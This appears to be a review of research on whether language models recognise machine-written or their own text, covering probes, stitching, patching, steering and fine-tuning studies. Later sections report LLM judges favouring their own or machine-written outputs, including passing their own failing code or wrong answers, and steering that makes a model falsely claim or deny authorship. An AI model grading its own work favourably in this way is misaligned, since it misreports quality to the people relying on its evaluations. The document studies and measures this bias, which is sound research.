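Labelled examples correct part of the post-trained models' mistake but don't remove what post-training added to it. Laubrock put up to 16 of them before each text, and with all 16, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 cases on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the summaries. A new threshold can't raise d′, so these examples, unlike the worked examples in the logic test, must have changed how the models ranked the texts and not only the threshold. But the post-trained models still scored below their base models. On the chats,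 Gemma 3 4B reached a d′ of 0.48 before post-training and only −0.27 after it.

### Where the change takes effect

Post-training could have changed how a model encodes the text, or only its *readout*, the way it turns that encoding into an answer. One test is to train a probe on the base model and apply it to the post-trained one. Probes transferred this way lost almost nothing at the positions of the text, but at the last position, which produces the answer, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in d′ on average in the upper third of the network. So the encoding of the text seems largely unchanged, while the answer position works differently. The evidence for the text positions comes mainly from the chats, because most probes on the other two corpora had the maximum score, which could hide small changes.

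Probes can't show what causes the change in the answers, so Laubrock also combined the two versions of a model directly. In *model stitching*, the lower layers come from one version and the upper layers from the other, and the residual stream passes from one to the other unaltered. This is possible because both versions started from the same weights. Activation patching is more selective, since it exchanges activations after a single layer and only at chosen positions in the prompt. These are the results for Apertus on the textbook summaries, with "tuned" for the version after supervised fine-tuning:

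| Apertus model | d′ |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 |
| Tuned | −0.04 |
| **Stitching** | |
| First 8 layers base, other 24 tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers tuned, other 24 base | −0.50 |
| **Patching after layer 16** | |
| Tuned, with base activations at the text | −0.11 |
| Tuned, with base activations after the text | 0.41 |
| Base, with tuned activations at the text | 0.43 |
| Base, with tuned activations after the text | −0.42 |

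The first 8 layers decided the result, rather than the upper layers, so fine-tuning didn't change only the last steps before the answer. OLMo 2 was similar, though the change built up over more layers. Its tuned version returned to about the base model's level when its bottom 16 layers came from the base model.

By the middle of the network, the difference between the base and tuned models lies in the activations at the question and the answer cue after it. Swapping these activations between the models transferred the whole difference, while swapping those at the text had almost no effect. In OLMo 2, patching base activations into the tuned model at the positions after the text raised it from −0.50 to 0.04, and patching tuned activations into the base model lowered it from −0.12 to −0.61. This is consistent with the tuned model encoding much the same information about the text as the base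 model but using it differently when it processes the question.

The text's own activations are still relevant, because information from them has already reached the later positions by layer 16. When Laubrock repeated the exchange at 12 different layers, the text positions accounted for part of the difference in the lower half of Apertus, up to 64 percent at one layer, but for none of it at any layer in OLMo 2. From layer 14 on, the positions after the text accounted for the difference in both models.

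These results come from only two models, and several of the combinations for Apertus gave values unexpectedly outside the range between its two versions. With a single tuned layer at the bottom and base layers above, d′ rose to 0.73. Stitching had no such effect when Laubrock tested the same models on whether factual statements were true. But those answers were far above chance, whereas the authorship scores of the two kinds of text are so close that a small disturbance can reorder them. The experiments are therefore better evidence of where the two versions differ than of how the difference arises.

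Steering adds little to this. Laubrock shifted the activations at the last position from "human" toward "AI" in 17 combinations of model, corpus and layer. In six, the shift affected the answer more than almost all of 100 comparison directions did, and in all six it made the model more inclined to answer "human". For Gemma 3 12B on the chats, the shift lowered the answer score by 7.4, a very large change in log probability.

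This result largely restates the answers, as Laubrock warns, even though it looks as if a model is reading an authorship direction backwards. The direction is a difference of means at the position that produces the answer, and the six cases are indeed those with the most negative d′. Steering at the text positions or in earlier layers would be a more independent test, but Laubrock did not try it.

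### Training a model to use the signal

The effect of post-training depends on the question. It greatly improved answers about negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Probes could separate true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, but the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 4.54, the highest value possible in this test. OLMo 2 improved from 0.80 to 3.36.

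Laubrock's explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to use what it encodes in its answers only if the training data contain suitable examples. The fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 include 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true. A search of the same data, and of a sample of the data for Apertus, found no requests to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The search may have missed unusually phrased requests, and a correlation across two questions is weak evidence for the explanation.

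A training experiment tests the idea more directly. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of its original training conversations and added about 2,000 questions about German news texts. In different versions, the added questions had correct authorship labels, random labels, or labels that called the more formal texts AI. Another version asked about the topic of the text instead. This is the d′ of the resulting answers about authorship:

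| Added questions | New texts from the same news data | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| "Formal means AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Topic of the text | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on news texts with correct labels was enough to make the model answer well on the newspaper segments, which GPT-5.4 had written, and on textbook summaries by ChatGPT. Neither GPT-5.4 nor ChatGPT had written any of the training texts. Practice with the question or the answer format can't explain the gain, because training with random labels or on the topic question had almost no effect on these two corpora. The base model already contained the information, since probe scores on the newspaper segments were at their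 maximum before the training. At the text positions, the scores barely changed afterwards.

The same training made the answers about the chats clearly worse than chance. The model had not lost the information, since a probe could still separate the chats about as well as before, with a d′ of 1.32. It had learned to rely on cues that distinguish machine-written from human news, and those cues lead to wrong answers in the chats. The individual answers support this, since they followed the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base model. A readout can therefore use information the model encodes and still give wrong answers on another genre.

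The "formal means AI" labels worked roughly as expected. Compared with random labels, they improved the answers on the textbook summaries, where the machine-written texts are more formal. They lowered d′ on the newspaper segments, where the human-written texts are more formal, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

The experiment doesn't explain why the official fine-tuning of OLMo 2 made its answers on news and textbooks worse. That training used about 940,000 conversations and adjusted all the model's weights. Laubrock's version without added questions used 2 percent of those conversations and a lighter method, and its answers stayed close to the base model's. Laubrock proposes removing parts of the original data, or adding more of them, to find out which parts cause the misreading. Conversations in which the assistant talks about AI would be an obvious part to test first.

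## Do models represent their own writing separately from machine writing in general?

Models probably represent their own writing separately from other machine writing only to a limited degree. Much of what researchers call self-recognition seems to be recognition of text that sounds like an AI assistant. The best evidence that a model responds specifically to its own text comes from how confidently it predicts that text, rather than from its answers when asked about authorship.

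The difference between "I wrote this" and "a machine wrote this" matters for LLM judges because Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked self-recognition to models' preference for their own text. A model that reads its text in a new conversation has no memory of writing it, so *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls self-recognition "amnesic authorship attribution". The model has to judge whether the text has the patterns typical of its own output.

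A good test would vary author and style separately. Suppose Llama writes one summary in its usual style and another in the style of a pirate, and Claude writes one in its usual style. If Llama recognises its own writing, it should label both of its summaries as its own, but not Claude's. If it recognises only the style of an assistant, it should label the two ordinary summaries as its own, but not the pirate one. The texts should also be similar in length and quality, because a model could otherwise use either to tell them apart.

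### A direction for "I wrote this"

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) is the first detailed study of self-recognition inside a model. The study used the assistant model Llama 3 8B Instruct and its base model. The model summarised articles in three datasets and continued passages in a fourth, with at least 1,000 texts in each. It then had to recognise its own text, shown either in a pair or alone. The prompt included the source material and the writer's instructions.

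When shown texts in pairs, the assistant model distinguished its own texts from human ones in all four datasets, and from other AI models' texts in every dataset except the continuations. But its texts were often longer, and it used length as a cue. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own texts from human ones, but it mostly lost the ability to tell them from other assistants' texts.

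The single-text test compared the probability a model gave to "yes" after its own text and after the human one. The assistant model gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text in 57, 61, 52 and 66 percent of cases in the four datasets. Chance is 50 percent, and the 52 percent result is not statistically distinguishable from it. The base model stayed between 48.5 and 50.3 percent.

Perplexity doesn't explain these answers. The assistant model's own texts had lower perplexity than the human ones in all four datasets, but relative perplexity was only weakly correlated with its choices (0.16 at most). In most cases the model would have done better by relying on perplexity. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that it probably learned its own style during post-training. The base model's results support this a little, since its answers also varied with length, but it labeled the longer texts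 as someone else's.

To find out how the assistant model makes the judgment, they selected 734 pairs of texts, one written by the model and one by a human, that it had judged correctly and confidently. They asked the model about each text again, giving it a choice of answers such as "Me" and "Someone else", and kept the 290 pairs in which it got both texts right. Then they subtracted the model's average activations for the human texts from its average activations for its own texts. The most useful of the resulting vectors came from the last position before the answer.

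Such a vector could simply encode a preference for certain answer words. The researchers therefore balanced which answer was "A" and which was "B". They also had the model produce words such as "Yes", "No", "I" and "He" in unrelated prompts, built a nuisance direction u of length 1 from the differences, and removed it from the vector:

v′ = v − (v · u) u

Adding the vector at layers 14 to 16 while the model wrote its answer could make the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. Steering also affected open-ended answers: the model attributed a news passage about election lawsuits to a journalist without steering, but answered "I think that I wrote this!" when the vector was added. Removing the vector at layer 16 lowered the share of texts the model claimed from about 50 percent to under 30 percent, regardless of who wrote them.

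These results show that the vector controls whether the model claims authorship, but not that it encodes information about the text. The vector comes from the answer position, in cases where the model was about to answer "me" for one text and "someone else" for the other. Steering with it should therefore produce those answers, much as in Laubrock's steering experiment.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem. Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector at every token of the text and at every layer, but not at the answer position. This "colouring" made the model more likely to claim the text as its own, and subtracting the vector had the opposite effect. The method also worked when the model chose between two texts by answering "1" or "2", where making the word "me" more likely would not help. So the model can use this direction in the text as a sign of its own authorship.

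But the model seems to rely very little on that direction when it reads ordinary text. Removing the vector from the text lowered the probability of the correct answer in only 53 to 58 percent of trials, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

### "Self" or "assistant-like"?

The controls for length and perplexity don't distinguish "self" from "assistant-like", because the vector comes only from the model's own texts and human ones. The texts that activate it most are cheerful and conversational, such as advice to take things one step at a time. The texts that activate it least include angry forum posts and dense technical prose. Any assistant would tend to write the first kind and avoid the second.

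Ackerman and Panickssery think a model could truly recognise itself and still fail to tell its own texts from other assistants' after trimming, since similar training gives assistants similar styles. That is possible, but a model that attributes any text in assistant style to itself would fail in the same way. They could have tested which explanation is right by measuring how strongly trimmed texts by GPT-4 or Claude activate the vector.

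The vector does seem to involve a concept of self in how the model answers. With steering, the model claimed to be Optimus Prime, which the prompt described as a humanoid robot, but it still didn't choose "I" as the Roman numeral for five. But a model can have a concept of "me" and still apply it to anything that sounds like an assistant.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) partly tests this. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote one-sentence news summaries in its ordinary voice and under prompts such as "You are pirate." Then, without a persona, it judged who wrote each one. The average probability it gave to "Me" was about 0.85 to 0.88 for its ordinary summaries and near zero for human ones. For the summaries it wrote in character, the average ranged from 0.89 for a librarian to 0.05 for a pirate. It was about as confident that it had written the base model's summaries as it was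 about its own.

The same network wrote the librarian's and the pirate's summaries, so its answers followed the voice rather than the source. When the model judged texts while playing a character, it usually claimed that character's texts as its own. As a pirate, it also claimed the dragon's texts (probability 0.97), but as a dragon, it was much less likely to claim the pirate's (0.30). G. calls the ability "really Assistant-recognition", which seems right for these answers. There were only about 30 summaries per condition, but the differences are very large.

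### Why tests of self-recognition disagree

*Know Thyself?* tested whether models could distinguish their own texts from those of other models, with no human texts included. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Each model then judged, for every text, whether it had written it. The models were right 82.1 percent of the time on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones, below the 90 percent that a model would get by always answering "no".

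A model can score below 90 percent and still be able to recognise its own text. Suppose it labels as its own 80 of the 100 texts it wrote and 135 of the 900 written by others. It is right on 80 + 765 = 845 of the 1,000 texts, or 84.5 percent, but its d′ is about 1.9, which is fairly good.

The F1 score is more informative. It combines recall, the share of a model's own texts that it labels as its own, with precision, the share of the texts it labels as its own that it did write. The model in this example would score 51 percent, and a model that labeled every text as its own would score 18 percent. All ten real models scored below 30 percent, so their answers contained little information about whether a text was their own.

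The models' answer scores may have contained more information about authorship than their yes-or-no answers. GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek almost never labeled a text as their own, and in one case GPT-5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without certainty. A biased threshold could explain this, like the one that hid most of what Qwen3 0.6B encoded about logic problems. *Know Thyself?* recorded only the yes-or-no answers, so it can't show how well the models' scores would have ranked the texts.

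When the models had to choose a text's author from a list of ten, they were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. On the long texts, 97.7 percent of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written 40 percent of the texts. Their reasoning often associated good writing with these families. Some failures concerned model names rather than the texts. GPT-5 once dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet, and half of GLM's answers about its identity named Claude. The near-chance result is out of date for naming other models, since the leading models of late 2026 can often name the developer of the model that wrote a text.

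In *Cognitive Surgery*, another version of *From Implicit to Explicit*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) agree that models fail on single texts but argue that the information is present internally. They tested Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B, using answers that people, ChatGPT and the other models gave to the same questions. The three models averaged 39, 49 and 49 percent. As evidence of earlier failures, Zhou and colleagues cite the base model's results from Ackerman and Panickssery, although the assistant model in that study scored above chance on three of four datasets.

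These tests differ in the texts they use for comparison and in how they score the model:

| Study | Texts by others | Judgment | Score without skill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackerman and Panickssery | Human | Higher probability of "yes" for own text | 50% | 52–66% |
| *Know Thyself?* | Nine other models | Yes or no | 90% (always "no") | 82% and 72% |
| *Know Thyself?* | Nine other models | Choice of ten names | 10% | 10–11% |
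| Zhou and colleagues | Humans and other models | Yes or no | 50% | 39–49% |

The positive result comes from the test that used only human texts for comparison and a score that doesn't depend on the threshold, which explains much of the conflict. A model that recognises assistant style but can't tell assistants apart would do well on the test in the first row and badly on those in the second and third.

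St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models and confirmed that the experimental design affects the result. Models recognized their own writing better in pairs than in single texts, and better when the texts were quoted in a user's message than when they appeared as the assistant's earlier replies. Accuracy also depended heavily on text quality. Models were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, and fell below chance when it came from a stronger one. The results for "which did you write?" and "which is better?" were closely related, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.89 for pairs.

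Models still showed some ability to recognize their own text when quality was roughly equal. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would pick out its own text when paired with text from a model that people rate equally highly. When the pairs appeared in a user's message, the estimates were above chance for 21 of 23 models, and clearly above for 17. This is the best evidence from models' answers that they can tell their own text from that of other machines. But a model may not rate the two texts equally even if people do. If it favors its own style, it could choose its own text on quality alone.

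### Does a probe find "self"?

Zhou and colleagues' positive evidence comes from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. For texts by the model and texts by another author, they found the 64 directions that capture most of the activations in each group. They attribute a new text to the group whose directions capture more of its activation h:

‖Vₛᵀh‖ > ‖Vₒᵀh‖ means "own"

Vₛ contains the directions for the model's own texts, and Vₒ contains those for the other author's texts. The procedure then pushes h strongly toward the word for the chosen answer. With it, the three models answered correctly 83, 66 and 88 percent of the time.

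These are an outside classifier's scores, because the push makes the model give the classifier's answer. The researchers labeled the model's own texts for the classifier. The scores therefore show that the activations differ between two authors, but not that the model represents one of them as itself. Some difference of this kind is unsurprising, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could distinguish five chatbots from their words alone.

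Most of the success came from easier comparisons. For Qwen, accuracy was 99.5 percent against human texts and 94 percent against ChatGPT's, but 66 percent against Llama's and 74 percent against DeepSeek's.

Zhou and colleagues think that the information is lost when the model converts its final activations into word probabilities. This explanation is weak, because the vocabulary has far more words than h has numbers, so the full set of probabilities can preserve nearly everything. A simpler possibility is that the model never learned to connect the difference to "yes" and "no".

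*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) reports much higher scores, but on an easier task. Three Llama models and Ministral 3 8B summarised BBC articles in a sentence or two. A linear probe on each model's average activations separated its summaries from the human ones with an AUC of at least 0.98, even without the article. Perplexity scored at least 0.97 with the article, but only between 0.32 and 0.52 without it. Removing capitals and punctuation and matching lengths changed the probe's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

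Ardoin and colleagues call this self-recognition, but they trained each probe only to tell a model's summaries apart from human ones. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B distinguished Ministral's summaries from human ones with 98.7 percent accuracy, compared with 98.0 percent for Llama's own. A probe that recognized only Llama's own writing should have rejected Ministral's. The Ministral probe transferred less well, with 77 to 81 percent accuracy on the Llama models' summaries, so it picked up something more specific. That could partly be length, since Ministral's summaries averaged 44 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B's 31 and the human ones 26.

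In a separate experiment, Ardoin and colleagues added an artificial fingerprint to a model's writing by steering the model, as it wrote, with a random vector in which 99.7 percent of the numbers were zero. The same model then read the text without steering, and a small neural network used the model's activations to identify which of two vectors had been used. For Llama 3.1 8B, the F1 score for whole texts was 99 percent. Without a trained network, comparing the activations with the two vectors identified the right vector 85 percent of the time.

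This fingerprint is a kind of watermark and is not evidence of whether a model naturally recognises its own text. It shows that a pattern in a model's activations can leave traces in the text it writes, and that the pattern is partly recreated when the model reads that text. The classifier performed close to chance on texts from a model with a different architecture. Natural writing might carry similar private traces, but nobody has shown that it does.

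### More confidence on its own text

*From Simulation to Enaction* gives more direct evidence that models respond differently to their own text. It measured output entropy, which is a model's uncertainty about the next token. Five assistant models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

The comparison went both ways, so the pattern can't be explained by one model's text being easier to predict. It also held when all five models used a pirate persona for both writing and reading, so it doesn't depend on the ordinary assistant voice. It was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo 3 32B, it was absent from the base model and appeared during supervised fine-tuning, at first only for text in the assistant's turn.

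A model could show this effect without representing "I wrote this". Its own text contains few surprising tokens, meaning tokens to which it assigns low probability, and steering Llama 3.1 70B toward low surprise lowered its output entropy. The result shows that models process their own text differently from other machines' text, but not that they represent whose text it is. This difference doesn't necessarily help them answer questions about authorship.

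### Words put in a model's mouth

Within a conversation, a model can also get information about authorship by comparing a reply with what it was about to write, because its activations from before the reply are still available. Lindsey (2026) tested this on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by *prefilling*, which means writing part of the model's reply for it.

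Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say it, Claude usually called it an accident. In other trials, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it.

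The model's answer can't be a judgment of style, because one word has hardly any style and the visible conversation was the same in both conditions. The experiment covered 50 combinations of sentence and word, and used vectors for unrelated words to control for the effect of adding any vector. Adding the matching vector after the forced reply did not have the same effect, so the answer depended on the model's state before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, just over halfway through the layers, and weaker in most other models.

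The evidence does not quite show that this state is an "intention". The vector might have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response when the model reconsidered it. Claude could still copy the sentence correctly in a separate check, but this only rules out the possibility that the vector had overwritten the words.

*From Simulation to Enaction* used activations that the model had produced itself. Llama 3.1 70B received a prompt such as "Think of a food" and a reply beginning "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, it reported a prefill with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. The researchers replaced the information that later positions could read from the user's prompt with the corresponding information from "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement lowered the probability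 even when they made it after the reply.

They interpret this as the model comparing the reply with a stored intention. But the replacement also changes what the model appears to have been asked, and a reply about haggis fits a request to describe haggis. The model may have compared the reply with the request instead. In either case, it used information from earlier in the conversation, which a judge reading a finished text in a new conversation doesn't have.

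## Do models rate machine-written text above human text of equal quality?

They sometimes do, but less generally than the first studies suggested. Models from 2023 and 2024 strongly preferred machine-written product descriptions, although people preferred the human ones. Results for newer models are mixed. One model judge ranked human texts far below machine texts, even though experts had ranked the human texts higher. Other judges favoured human summaries at least as strongly as people did. The judges in these experiments saw only the texts, not who wrote them.

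Equal quality is hard to establish because every measure of quality depends on somebody's judgment. If a judge prefers the machine's text, that text may simply be better. Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, each with a different limitation.

### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model. The descriptions covered 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote the machine versions and made the choices. They had to recommend a product, pick a paper for a literature review based on its abstract, or recommend a film to buy.

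The three experiments differ in how well they control for content. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of facts, and the models wrote from that list and the product's title, so the machine versions had no extra facts unless the models made them up. For the abstracts, the models read the rest of the paper and had to roughly match the original's length. For the films, the models got only the title and year, so their summaries could mention quite different parts of the plot.

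Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, also chose between the human texts and those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often models and people picked the machine-written version, in percent:

| Item | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89 | 36 | 66 | 29 |
| Paper abstracts | 78 | 61 | 60 | 49 |
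| Films | 70 | 58 | 56 | 57 |

The models chose the machine's version more often than people did in five of the six comparisons, by a very wide margin for products.

Many of the models also tended to pick whichever text came first, or whichever came second. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so this bias favours neither the human nor the machine text, but it still pulls the percentages toward 50. Suppose a model picks the first text 80 percent of the time regardless of content, and in the remaining cases picks the machine's text 90 percent of the time. It then picks the machine's text in 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 percent of all cases, which hides most of its preference.

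The figures for people may be slightly too low. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the raw counts. For GPT-3.5's product descriptions, people chose the machine's text 94 times, chose the human text 185 times, and had no preference 42 times. The reported 29 percent includes the "no preference" answers in the total. Excluding them raises it to 34 percent, which is the fairer comparison because the models' figures exclude invalid answers. This correction is too small to overturn the result for products. The earlier version also tested a much smaller model, Qwen1.5 4B, which chose machine-written texts only 50 to 56 percent of the time.

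### Bias or better writing?

Yu's letter *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (2025) raised two main objections. The models might be favouring a particular style without recognising AI authorship. The human texts might also be less polished, especially if amateurs wrote them, so Yu asked for comparisons with expert writing.

Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions, that researchers work hard on abstracts, and that the film summaries came from Wikipedia. They also pointed out that they had defined the bias as how much more models prefer machine text than people do. If the machine texts were simply better, people should have preferred them too. They largely accepted the first objection and said the effect could be a "halo effect", in which AI style makes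 the thing described seem better. They consider that a defect too, since prose style is weak evidence about a product.

The reply is convincing for products but less so for abstracts and films. To see why, suppose people's ratings measure quality correctly, and write qₘ for the quality of the machine's text and qₕ for that of the human text. A judge's scores for the two might then differ by

D = k(qₘ − qₕ) + s

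where k is how strongly the judge responds to quality and s is the bonus for machine-written text. Subtracting people's preference, qₘ − qₕ, from D does not isolate s, because k also affects the result. If the human text is better by 2 points and the judge responds half as strongly as people do, then D = −1. The judge is one point more favourable to the machine than people are, although s is zero. A judge that responds *more* strongly than people would produce the same illusion when the machine's text is better.

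As long as k is positive, though, only a bonus can make the judge prefer the text that people rank lower, so a reversal is much better evidence of a bonus than a gap is. The product descriptions show a reversal, because people mostly preferred the human-written ones and models mostly preferred the machine-written ones. For abstracts and film summaries, people and models both leaned toward GPT-4's versions, and the models may just have been more consistent.

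Even a reversal depends on treating people's ratings as the measure of quality. People may care about different things or be biased against machine writing. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of answers to health questions, the odds that a human rater gave a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for answers by other humans. The corresponding ratio for models rating answers from their own family was 1.66 for Gemini, 1.23 for GPT-5, 1.05 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for MedGemma, which rated its own family's answers lower. The human answers may have deserved their ratings, but the result is a reason not to treat human preference as neutral.

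### What a table of writers and judges can show

Because the same five models wrote and chose, Laurito and colleagues' data can also show whether each model especially liked its own text. The results form a *generator-by-selector matrix*, with a row for each writer and a column for each judge. Here is an invented one with two models, showing how often each judge prefers the model's text to a human's, in percent:

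| Text by | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 90 |
| Model B | 60 | 70 |

Model A chooses its own text more often than B's, which looks like self-preference. But B also prefers A's text, and by the same 20 points. To separate the two effects, compare the average of the cells where a model judges itself with the average of the others:

γ = (80 + 70)/2 − (90 + 60)/2 = 0

If both models chose their own text 10 points more often, γ would be 10. The calculation removes any advantage a writer has with all judges and any general preference a judge has for machine text.

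Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the three matrices from the public data, which contain 21,828 valid choices, and calculated γ for each. All rates are in percent:

| Item | Own text | Other models' text | γ, in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8 | 77.5 | +1.3 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5 | 61.5 | −1.0 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4 | 62.0 | +5.4 | 0.07 |
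| All three | | | +1.9 | 0.14 |

The p-values come from shuffling. Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as "self" for each writer in all 120 possible ways, and for the combined data 17 of the 120 gave a γ at least as large as the real one. A premium of 5 points would have had a 97 percent chance of showing up in the combined data, but one of 3 points or less could easily have gone unnoticed. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest. The counts are public, so others can repeat the calculation.)

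All five models favoured machine-written text, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 percent of the time. Search systems also tend to favour machine-written passages, according to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026).

A model's tendency to favor one position can badly distort individual results. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions in only 63 percent of trials, but in 72 percent of the pairs it picked the same position regardless of which text was there. In the remaining pairs, it picked its own text 83 percent of the time, about as often as it picked other models' texts.

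A matrix like this can't show why all judges rate a writer's text highly. GPT-4's row would have high numbers throughout if it wrote better descriptions than the sellers did, or if the judges shared a bias toward machine style. The human comparison is needed to distinguish these explanations. A high γ also wouldn't prove that models recognise themselves, since a model might favour the phrases it tends to use. Żatuchin ran the same test on a matrix by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written, and γ was 14.8 points. But a model's own passage also repeats the answer the model would give without a passage, so the model may have favoured it for its content.

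### Tasks with a right answer

Researchers can avoid disputes about quality by using questions with checkable answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families solve mathematics problems, answer factual questions and write code. Each model then compared its own answers with those of seven other models. Chen and colleagues focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

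When models preferred their own answers, they were usually justified. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B was right in 97 percent of the cases where it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86 percent of the time.

These figures are compatible because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all 96 of those pairs and in 3 of the 4 where it is wrong. Then 96 of the 99 picks of its own answer, or 97 percent, are correct, but it still picks its own answer in 75 percent of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

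Such votes need not be favouritism. A model that gets a problem wrong probably doesn't understand it well, and may misjudge anyone's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer by another model and asked the judge again. For each question x, they calculated

Δ(x) = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for the other model's wrong answer)

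In both cases the alternative is the same, better answer. Here are invented probabilities for four questions that a judge got wrong:

| Question | Own wrong answer | Other model's wrong answer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| *Average* | *0.60* | *0.55* | *0.05* |

With the older method, we would report that the judge picks its own wrong answers 60 percent of the time. But it also picks another model's wrong answers 55 percent of the time, so self-preference could account for only 5 percentage points. We can test whether this gap is more than chance by dividing the average Δ by its standard error. The four differences have a standard deviation of 0.071, so the standard error is 0.071/√4 = 0.035 and the ratio is 1.41. With four questions, chance alone would produce a ratio at least this high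 about 13 percent of the time.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier experimental designs, with 37,448 comparisons. Only 51 percent of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and on average 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. According to the body of the paper, the baseline explains the other 89.6 percent, although the abstract is worded as if that were the share that exceeded the baseline. A large drop is unsurprising, since the original figure is an error rate and any judge makes errors.

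The remainder varies a lot by model and task. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's preference for its own mistakes fell from 35.5 percent to 0.3 points, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 65.4 percent to 23.3 points, which is still strong. On news summaries the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. Chen and colleagues had found that judges favoured their own mistakes less when they reasoned at length before the verdict, but with the baseline in place the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models got worse.

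The baseline has two limits. First, two wrong answers can be wrong to different degrees, although the results held up when Roytburg and colleagues used only stand-ins with the same wrong answer. The second limit matters more for human writers, because the stand-in answers also come from language models. A judge's general liking for machine writing would therefore raise both probabilities and cancel out in the subtraction. The method is good at isolating self-preference, but it can't show whether a judge prefers machine writing to human writing.

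### Scoring one criterion at a time

Developers increasingly use rubrics, in which the judge decides separately whether a text meets each of several criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. For each judge, they divided how often it wrongly passed its own failures by how often it passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a judge that passes 3 percent of its own failures and 2 percent of the others' has a ratio of 1.5.

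On simple instructions, most ratios were close to 1, and only two were clearly above it. On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, compared with 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio must come from few errors.

Pombal and colleagues considered whether GPT-5's failures were just harder to spot. They sorted the programs into four groups by how often all 12 judges misjudged them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the groups. This rules out general difficulty fairly well, but GPT-5 may still misread a problem in the same way when it writes a program and when it judges one, and so miss the error. It would then favour its own code without responding to its style or authorship.

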